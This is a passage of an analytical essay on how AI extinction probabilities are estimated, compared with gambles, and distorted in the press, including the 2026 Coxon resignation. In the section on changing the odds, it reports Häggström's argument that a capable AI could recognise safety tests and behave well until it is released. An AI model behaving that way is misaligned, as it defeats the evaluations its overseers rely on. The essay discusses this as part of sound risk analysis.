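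Before the Challenger disaster, the Shuttle's flight record would hardly have helped anyone choose between the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss. There was a 79% chance of that happening if the engineers were right, and it was almost certain if the managers were right, so the record slightly favoured the managers. The engineers were closer to the truth because they knew how the parts failed.

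The safety case for an American particle collider that started up in 2000 contained an error, though its conclusion has held up. One analysis behind the safety report put the risk of destroying the Earth through "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis took around 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The error in the safety case was to treat the Earth's long survival of natural particle collisions as evidence of safety, although people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005. After correcting for it, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

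In 2008 Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, would not cause a catastrophe. Each later argument was needed only if the earlier ones failed. Existing theory implied that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes created by cosmic rays would already have done visible harm if they were dangerous. If they could lose their charge, dangerous ones created by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Three independent arguments that each had a 1% chance of failing would all fail one time in a million. These three rely on some of the same physics, so combining them reduces the chance of error by less than that.

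Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the risk from flawed arguments had to be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was. The collider has run for years without harm, which someone who put the risk at one in a million would also have expected.

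Because these cases are famous, we can't use them to judge how often expert safety estimates fail. But they show that careful experts can miss something important, and that an error doesn't necessarily mean danger. Physicists could check their arguments against stars, cosmic rays and previous explosions. People who estimate AI risk have no theory as well tested, which is a reason to distrust both very low and very high numbers.

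### Trusting a forecaster's judgment

People with no past cases to count and no theory to calculate from can still give a number that feels right to them. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that it was invisible on the organisers' graph. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found the kind of speculation about superintelligence that anyone might offer.

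Some guesses go wrong because people treat a middling probability as the modest answer. Someone can know very little about a danger and still have good grounds to think it very unlikely. In an example from titotal, a man who knows little about volcanoes is asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. He thinks 99% confidence in either direction would be arrogant, so he says 5%. Scientists put the probability at about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Robins reasoned similarly when he called any P(doom) below 1% overconfident.

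Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record of accurate forecasts can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two will differ on only one question in a hundred. Their Brier scores will differ by an average of less than 0.0001 on those questions, and less than 0.000001 across all questions. Chance variation in the scores is so much larger that it would take about a trillion questions to tell the two forecasters apart.

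The calculation is correct, but the conclusion that nobody could detect the exaggeration depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Researchers could instead ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent disasters, about five should happen. If none does, the forecaster is very probably exaggerating, since an accurate forecaster would see this less than 1% of the time. The difficulty is finding hundreds of independent disasters with short deadlines, and then showing that skill at forecasting them carries over to AI.

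Cosmos Institute makes a broader objection. If someone gives doom a 30% chance, no outcome can show that the number was wrong, because both doom and survival are compatible with it. The same is true of a single 30% forecast of rain, though weather forecasters make enough forecasts for others to check them. A P(doom) can also have consequences that people can test. Suppose someone at 30% says that a certain laboratory result would raise her estimate to 60%, and that its absence would lower it to 10%. If q is her probability for that result, then

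0.3 = 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q)

so q must be 40%. She has made a forecast that other people can check, and if she made many of them, they could check her calibration. Most people who state a P(doom) never say what would change it. The sceptics and concerned experts who did say so in 2023 mostly expected even their best tests to change it very little.

A forecast also depends on the precautions the forecaster expects. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that astronomers are certain to deflect. The chance of an impact is close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI, because companies already work on control as part of making a good product, so nobody can say what the risk would be without precautions. But forecasters can state which precautions they assume, as the Delphi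 panel did, and without that information a low P(doom) is a poor argument against precautions.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on judgment too. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a claim about probability. They argue that exaggerated estimates should be examined more closely than low ones because the people who want restrictions should have to justify them. That is a view about who bears the burden of proof, and it doesn't make the low estimates more accurate.

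### Numbers or words?

Readers can misunderstand words such as "unlikely" or "serious", which someone who distrusts all these numbers might prefer. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

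Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether precise numbers contain real information. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category, as if the forecaster had used a phrase, and compared the Brier scores before and after. The average increase in error was:

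| Number of categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as in "we judge that" | 31.4% | 562% |
| Three, as in low, medium or high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |

Rounding reduced the superforecasters' accuracy most because they often gave accurate probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If a superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding to the midpoint of one of seven equal categories turns the 2% into about 7% and raises the score to 0.0051. The percentage increases in error look dramatic partly because the original errors were so small. Even so, Friedman and colleagues provide strong evidence against the common view that world politics is too complicated for numbers to mean anything. Forecasters didn't need to be especially educated or good at mathematics to benefit from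 precision. Practice and an hour's training in probability mattered more.

Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus collectively gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022, and 70% on 11 February. President Biden called an invasion "a distinct possibility" on 28 January, but that phrase would have fitted any of the three figures. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a single success, and people remember it because the forecast came true.

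The evidence that precise probabilities improve forecasts is weakest for long-range forecasts and small probabilities, which matter most here. Participants in the study by Friedman and colleagues made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the researchers say that their data can't describe forecasts several years ahead. For probabilities below about 14%, rounding made ordinary forecasters' errors larger on average but slightly smaller on the median question. Friedman had said of an earlier version of the research, in the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, that precision helped most with very small probabilities. The published results support that for superforecasters but not clearly for everyone else.

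His example was the difference between 5% and 2%, and estimates of AI risk often differ by much more. The average superforecaster lost accuracy when the researchers rounded forecasts into fewer than about 11 equal categories. With 11 categories, each would be about nine percentage points wide, so 3%, 0.38% and one in a million would all fall into the lowest one. Differences that small barely change the Brier score, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell such probabilities apart.

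For an event like extinction by AI, a numerical estimate is still useful for showing that two people disagree by a factor of ten, and breaking the estimate into steps can show where they disagree. The decimal places aren't useful, though, because Robins could have turned the same beliefs into 4.9% or 17.42%, depending only on how he averaged them.

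## How does AI risk differ from a bet with known odds?

A 10% chance of extinction is hard to picture, so writers on AI often compare it with a gamble whose odds everyone understands, most commonly Russian roulette. The player puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at their own head and pulls the trigger. The chance of dying is 1 in 6, which anyone can work out without an expert.

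### Where the comparisons come from

The astronomer Martin Rees used Russian roulette in *Our Final Century* (2003), a book about threats to civilisation. *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020) quotes his verdict that playing is "blazingly foolish" for anyone who doesn't place a very low value on their life. Rees gave civilisation an even chance of collapsing this century, which is worse than the game's 1 in 6, but he included collapses from which it might recover.

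The figure of 1 in 6 comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher who also co-wrote the 2008 paper on flawed arguments. In *The Precipice* (2020), he gave it as the chance that humanity dies out or suffers an unrecoverable collapse from any cause within the next hundred years. He put the chance at 1 in 10 for AI alone, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for climate change, so a revolver representing his view of AI would need ten chambers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him asking readers not to treat the numbers as precise. He meant them to show "the right order of magnitude", so the exact match with a six-chamber revolver means little.

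Ord's main point about Russian roulette was that the risk is repeated. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Precipice* puts it, humanity "cannot carry on playing" and will destroy itself unless it soon becomes much safer. Others have applied the comparison to AI alone. The lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who think nobody can control an AI that improves itself, wrote in 2023 that even the safer kinds of AI would mean playing "with a live round in almost every chamber". Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, was more concerned with who is taking the risk. He called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play with everyone's lives (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*).

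When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused companies of "gambling with our lives", as Tom's Hardware reports in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His accusation is the same complaint without any odds.

In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) used a comparison with a plane to make a point about how to treat expert opinion. They asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. They took the numbers from a 2022 survey of AI researchers. By their account, half of the more than 700 participants gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

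Suppose half of a plane's engineers think it has a 10% chance of crashing and the other half think it is perfectly safe. A passenger who trusts both halves equally would put the chance of a crash at 5%, and almost nobody would knowingly board a plane with that risk. The passenger doesn't have to settle the engineers' dispute before refusing to fly.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called the plane comparison "wildly misleading". He argued that engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from well-understood physics and a great deal of data, while AI researchers' estimates of doom are "just made-up numbers". This is a good reason to trust the AI researchers less, but it may not be enough to justify boarding the plane. Suppose the worried engineers put the risk of a crash at 10%, and the passenger gives them only a 1% chance of being right and otherwise thinks the plane safe. The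 risk is still 0.01 × 10%, or one crash in a thousand flights, which is far too high for a journey that the passenger could make on another plane.

These comparisons can show that a given probability of disaster would be unacceptable, but not that the probability is right. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a billion can agree that nobody should board the plane or play the game and still see no reason to stop building AI.

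### The features that differ

AI differs from Russian roulette in at least six ways that could affect the decision:

| Feature | Russian roulette | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the odds | Anyone can count the chambers | People judge them, and differ by factors of a hundred or more |
| Further rounds | The gun and the odds stay the same | Each new system differs from the last |
| The player's influence | None | Safety work can lower the risk and haste can raise it |
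| Worst loss | One life | Everyone alive, and all later generations |
| Prize | A fixed sum of money | Unknown, but possibly cures for most diseases |
| Who bears the loss | The player, who agreed to play | Everyone, including people who never agreed |

Some of these differences make AI harder to justify than the game, and others make it easier. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) examines a similar list by comparing OpenAI's decision to release a new model with a taxi driver's offer to jump a canal bridge that is starting to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström finds three main differences: nobody has a reliable probability for the AI disaster, the potential gains and losses from AI are far larger, and only the driver asks the people he puts at risk. In his view, all three give the company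 a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

That is clearest for the missing permission. An unreliable probability could be lower than 1% as well as higher. The stakes also depend on how the prize compares with the loss, and in the taxi the prize is only five minutes. A passenger with 40 years left has about 4.2 million five-minute periods ahead, so measured purely in time, the jump would be worth it only if the risk of death were below 1 in 4.2 million. If AI could greatly lengthen people's lives, the same reasoning would allow a much larger risk.

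### What the player could win

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe, whereas humanity has no safe option. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and other technologies may bring dangers of their own. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a heart patient who will otherwise die soon.

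His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine lowers everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom's later models add the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. They also account for people's dislike of risk, since few would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. For many parameter values, the best plan in these models is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few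 years before full deployment.

In comparing AI risk to surgery, Bostrom explicitly counts only the interests of people alive today. When a patient dies in surgery, the rest of humanity survives, but extinction would kill everyone and prevent all later generations from existing. Readers who care about those future generations have a reason to reject the comparison even if they accept all of Bostrom's numbers. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that Bostrom states the comparison as fact when it holds only under unusual assumptions. Another replied that the paper's subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", states those assumptions.

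In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström also doubts that people want this bargain. He predicts that, if asked, the average person would accept less than a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, but Bostrom's model doesn't show what people would choose either.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Two people can therefore agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction but disagree about whether the risk is reckless or worth taking. A better estimate of the risk wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about the benefits of AI and whose future counts.

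### Risk and ambiguity

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Roulette is an example of risk. Decision theorists now often use "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the odds themselves, following Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*.

Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone will draw one ball, and a person may choose between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D:

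| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose A over B, and D over C. Both choices avoid the ambiguity, since A wins with a known chance of 1/3 and D with a known chance of 2/3. But no single set of probabilities can explain them. If a person chooses A over B because red seems likelier than black, then

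P(red) > P(black)

If the same person chooses D over C because its winning colours seem likelier, then

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first choice. These choices also break a rule in the theory of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Under that rule, the payment for yellow shouldn't affect which bet a person prefers, because A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do C and D.

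Ellsberg put the choices informally to leading economists and decision theorists and gave them time to reconsider. Some followed the rule, but others, including Savage himself, broke it and stood by their choices after they understood the conflict. A minority preferred the ambiguous bets, and Ellsberg thought these people no less reasonable.

Someone might feel the same way about AI and refuse to bet on a catastrophe at 1 in 10, and also refuse to bet against one at the matching odds, because they don't trust any number. A single P(doom) wouldn't describe that person's choices.

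Defenders of expected-utility theory, which tells people to weigh the value of each outcome by its probability, reply that ambiguity makes no difference to a single bet. If someone has no reason to expect more black balls than yellow ones, black has a 1/3 chance for them, the same as red. They can even get rid of the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. If the urn holds 10 black and 50 yellow balls, their chance of winning is

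½ × 10/90 + ½ × 50/90 = 1/3

and every other mixture gives the same result. On this view, a person whose uncertainty about AI averages out to a 1-in-6 chance of catastrophe should treat one irreversible decision exactly as they would treat one pull of the trigger. The coin doesn't carry over to AI, because nobody can toss one to decide whether they will benefit from a safe AI or a deadly one. That may be a reason to treat the two cases differently, and some decision rules do ask for more caution when the odds are unknown.

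Nassim Taleb, a former trader, objects more broadly to such comparisons in *The Black Swan* (2007). He calls treating life like a casino game the "ludic fallacy", from the Latin word for a game. The rules of a casino game fix the possible outcomes and their odds, but real dangers can include ones nobody has listed. Taleb's example is a Las Vegas casino that guarded against cheats and lucky gamblers, then suffered one of its largest losses when a tiger mauled its star performer. People who add up the known routes to an AI catastrophe can likewise miss an unknown one. The objection has less force against Rees or Russell, who didn't use roulette to calculate a risk.

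### One round and several

Ambiguity makes a clear difference once there are several rounds. Suppose one player uses a six-chamber revolver with one bullet and spins the cylinder before each shot. A second player's revolver is equally likely to be empty or to hold two bullets. The second player's risk in the first round is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/6, the same as the first player's.

Over six rounds, the first player's chance of survival is (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. The second player's is ½ × 1 + ½ × (2/3)⁶, or about 54%. The gap widens with further rounds:

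| Rounds | Survival with one known bullet | Survival with none or two bullets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 69% | 72% |
| 6 | 33% | 54% |
| 12 | 11% | 50% |

The difference arises because each round the second player survives is evidence that the gun is empty. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is empty should raise that to 60% after seeing the player survive one round. The risk in the next round then falls to 0.4 × 1/3, or about 13%. After the player has survived five rounds, it is about 4%. The first player's risk stays at 1 in 6 however long the game lasts.

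This works only because the second player keeps the same gun. If the player got a new gun before every round, each with its own even chance of being empty, the player would learn nothing about the next gun by surviving, and the chance of surviving six rounds would again be 33%.

The first nuclear test, in 1945, resembled the second player's game. The laws of physics already determined whether such an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and the physicists were unsure only because their knowledge was incomplete. When the first bomb didn't ignite it, they had strong reason to think similar bombs wouldn't either.

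A series of AI systems is harder to classify. Häggström warns companies against applying a limit such as Aaronson's 2% to each new model separately. If every release carried its own independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. But if there were a 2% chance that today's methods produce a deadly system at the first release, and a 98% chance that they never do, the total risk would be 2% after one release and still 2% after 35.

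The risks from successive AI models are probably partly linked. Models built by similar methods share many faults, so a harmless one is some evidence that the next will be harmless too, but a more capable model may be able to do damage that earlier ones could not. Häggström is right that any limit on acceptable risk should apply to the whole series of models, though his calculation gives the total risk only if the individual risks are independent.

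### Changing the odds

Someone playing Russian roulette can't make the gun safer between rounds, but AI developers can study a system and correct its faults before releasing it. In his estimate of 1 in 6, Ord already assumes that humanity will take the dangers seriously and act on them. He thinks the risk would be about twice as high if it didn't.

Developers can also learn about the odds without risking everyone's lives. In one of Bostrom's models, a new system is equally likely to have a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% chance of causing a catastrophe, which averages 50%. The developer runs a safety test, and the system's chance of failing it equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If the system passes, the average falls to about 20%, and if it fails, the average rises to about 80%, leaving aside any repairs. A developer who waits for the results can therefore do better than one who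 fixes the launch date in advance. Bostrom points out that tests have this value only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

The calculation also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. Häggström argues that a sufficiently capable system could recognise a test and behave well until its release. If dangerous systems learned to pass as often as safe ones, a pass would leave the estimate at 50%. He also points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter in use. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described the model as "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and asked for further research. Häggström thinks OpenAI's report closely resembles the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere.

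Some actors also have more power than others to lower the odds. According to Bove, Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to stop the race, but that none can do so alone because investors would replace them and rivals would overtake them. If he is right, a single company can make its own systems safer but do little about the total risk. Governments acting together could do more, which is why Russell addressed his complaint to them.

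### Who agreed to play?

A person who plays Russian roulette chooses to risk their own life. The heads of AI companies have chosen to risk theirs too, since they would die in an extinction, but they are also risking the lives of people who haven't made that choice. If AI development went well, the company heads would gain an unusually large share of the wealth and power.

Medicine relies on informed consent, where a patient learns the risks and may refuse. Häggström doubts that it can extend to a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, and without a veto some people would bear risks they had refused. In 2025 he called for democratic elections with AI risk as a central issue and well-informed voters. In his reply to Bostrom he called the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum.

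Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out how risks and benefits are divided among people, because a single patient bears the risk and gets the benefit. With AI, the people who would gain most from haste are often not those with the most to lose. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life if it went well. For someone with 10 years left, building it would increase life expectancy if the risk of extinction were below 1 − 10/30, or 67%. For someone with 60 years left, the risk would have to be below 1 − 60/80, or 25%. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

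A delay also harms people who never agreed to it. If superintelligence would cure a disease, some patients who would have lived will die while the world waits. This weakens the claim that consent always favours caution, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide for both these patients and the people put at risk by going ahead.

### What survival can show

Humanity has survived every AI system released so far. Whether that is reassuring depends partly on how to weigh evidence that only survivors can observe, which is an old puzzle.

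*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out the puzzle in a simple model. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe in some past period, and Q the probability that humans would exist today if it had happened. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that humans exist, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the catastrophe strikes half of all Earth-like planets, and humans appear on only one in ten of those it strikes but on all the others. Only about 9% of the planets with humans would then have been struck, so people who assumed that their own planet's history was typical would greatly underestimate the danger. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this effect makes people underestimate how often asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars cause catastrophes that leave no observers. "Anthropic" here means "to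 do with observers" and does not refer to the company.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose 1,000 people each play six rounds of Russian roulette, 500 with an empty gun and 500 with two bullets. All 500 with empty guns survive, along with about 44 of the others. If every survivor concludes that their gun was probably empty, 92% of them are right. Their survival is good evidence even though none could have observed their own death. Similarly, a dangerous planet is less likely to have observers, so people's existence is a reason to think their planet is safer. That offsets the gap in the historical record.

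Defenders of the anthropic shadow reply that a survivor was certain to find themselves alive whichever gun they had, so being alive can't favour either. The dispute is about whether people should count their own existence as evidence. In the gun example, the critics seem to have the better argument, since the survivors who follow their advice are mostly right. Researchers can also avoid the problem by using evidence that doesn't depend on survival. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, the paper that corrected the collider safety case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed rather late.

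Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. Ord can cite about 200,000 years of human survival as evidence that natural extinction risks are small, but people have lived with capable AI systems for only a few years. If those systems had carried a 1% risk of extinction each year, humanity would still have had a 95% chance of surviving five years. Survival is even weaker evidence than this suggests, because Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities a loss of control would require, so surviving them doesn't show whether more capable systems would be safe.

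Smaller failures are more informative, because people are still there to study them, as the Space Shuttle's engineers studied how its parts failed.

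## What happens to expert probabilities in public debate?

Few people read forecasting studies. Most come across P(doom) as a single percentage in a news story, possibly without a definition of doom or a time frame. In September 2026, one researcher's percentage spread worldwide within a day or two. His exact words are on record, so we can check the retellings against them.

### A resignation and a reply

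On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, but didn't call it fake. Coxon thought researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making that choice alone.

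That night Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

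Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models was low. According to the British radio station Gaydio, he was worried about superintelligence that might arise when AI builds a smarter version of itself.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, calling for an international treaty on AI. US Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

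Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with two similar warnings that AI researchers had issued earlier. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. One explanation for the reaction to Coxon's post is that Americans had since turned against the industry, mainly over data centres and electricity bills. Another is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. As Lichtenberg notes, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning. Similarly, Hubinger's estimate remained one person's estimate even when ten publications repeated it.

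### How the number changed

The next day, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's estimate beside figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It described Hubinger's position as one that AI's most influential figures had echoed for years. But the original statements differ in what they predict:

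| Speaker | Probability | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | None given | AI "could kill us all" | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Within thirty years |

Coxon's "end of the decade" and Hubinger's "next decade" sound alike, but the periods they describe end almost six years apart. Journalists started to confuse them at once. The first Axios report quoted both men accurately, but its opening sentence said all three Anthropic researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". On 16 September, the journalist Amanda Shendruk quoted Hubinger's post correctly in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), but a few lines later described it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Five days later,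 The Irish Times ran *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a column whose headline went on to ask whether to invest in a pension and whose subheading put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at almost 90%.

Moving the deadline from September 2036 to the end of 2030 makes the claim much more alarming. If the risk of extinction is 10% over the ten years to September 2036, and is the same in every year, the risk by the end of 2030 is 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4.4%. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would, at the same yearly rate throughout, mean about 22% over the whole ten years. Hubinger was worried about systems that don't exist yet, so his figure for 2030 could be below 4.4%, or close to his figure for 2036 if he expects those systems very soon.

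Reports of Hinton's estimate usually omit its deadline. The writer Andrew Doyle gives it as thirty years, but Axios and Lichtenberg report only the 10% to 20%. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's range would imply a risk of 3.5% to 7% in the first ten years, which would make him noticeably less worried than Hubinger.

News reports attached Amodei's 25% to different outcomes. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his P(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term before giving the figure. He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well". That leaves no probability for anything in between, so he was probably conveying a rough impression rather than forecasting a defined event. Axios defined P(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took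 him to include badly misused AI and threats to the systems society depends on. Windows Central wrote of a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all".

By September 2026 a version of the figure had reached the British parliament. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and UnHerd (2026) quotes him as saying that the bosses of AI firms gave the technology a 10% to 25% chance of ending all human life. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had given the same range for Amodei, again defining P(doom) as the destruction of humanity. Amodei is partly to blame because he answered a question about doom without explaining what he meant by it.

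Survey results change in the same way. A writer in The Spectator Australia took the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and called it a one in twenty chance of "losing all humanity very soon". That median came from a question about extinction or a permanent loss of human power within the next 100 years.

Retellings can even change who an estimate is attributed to. Hubinger used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" for the 10% estimate. In a PBS NewsHour discussion, this became "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance", as if the company's researchers had agreed on a figure.

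Other outlets were more careful. Tom's Hardware kept the ten-year deadline, although it joked that the odds were slightly worse than the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs. Gaydio and the Bahraini news site GDN Online both included Hubinger's remark that current models pose little risk. The examples above show how people can distort a forecast when they repeat it, but not how often this happens.

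### The case against giving a number

Some critics would prefer that insiders give no percentages. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will assume it is based on expertise and evidence. He points out that nobody has the kind of data on extinction by AI that epidemiologists had on COVID. Gold also objects that Hubinger left college only in 2019, and that neither he nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience.

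The point about their age is weaker than the one about evidence, because a longer career wouldn't supply the missing data. Hinton is in his late seventies and gives a similar figure. According to Scribner, he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Shendruk is blunter, calling P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" supported only by the speaker's reputation. Axios' reporters say that inside a laboratory, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but people outside interpret it like the failure rate of an aircraft or a drug.

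Gold also cites the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thinks it is irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear. Whether it is irresponsible depends on how strong the evidence is. If the danger is real, frightening people about it may be responsible, so his objection should convince only people who already think the warning is unjustified.

The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, focuses more on what such forecasts are for. Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert forecasts was to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that this doesn't work well when the event would kill everyone. The forecaster can still gain attention and a reputation, whether or not the forecast is any good. Harford's example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods didn't work especially well but who heavily advertised his successes.

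Even an accurate estimate may be of little use. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not seriously consider what form the computers would take. The company could have forecast demand exactly and still failed to anticipate laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew the risk of an AI catastrophe was 10% would still not know whether to guard against engineered viruses or systems that escape control.

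Harford and Shendruk both worry that talk of extinction distracts people from other dangers. Harford names nuclear war, pandemics and financial collapse. Shendruk points to the more than 1,600 incidents in the AI Incident Database, including one in which scammers used faked videos of Canada's prime minister to take almost $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. It isn't clear that extinction talk has this effect. In Lichtenberg's account, anger about data centres came first and helped the extinction warning spread, which suggests that one worry can also strengthen another. Coxon's post drew an enormous audience without giving a percentage, so percentages can't be the whole problem.

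### The case for giving one

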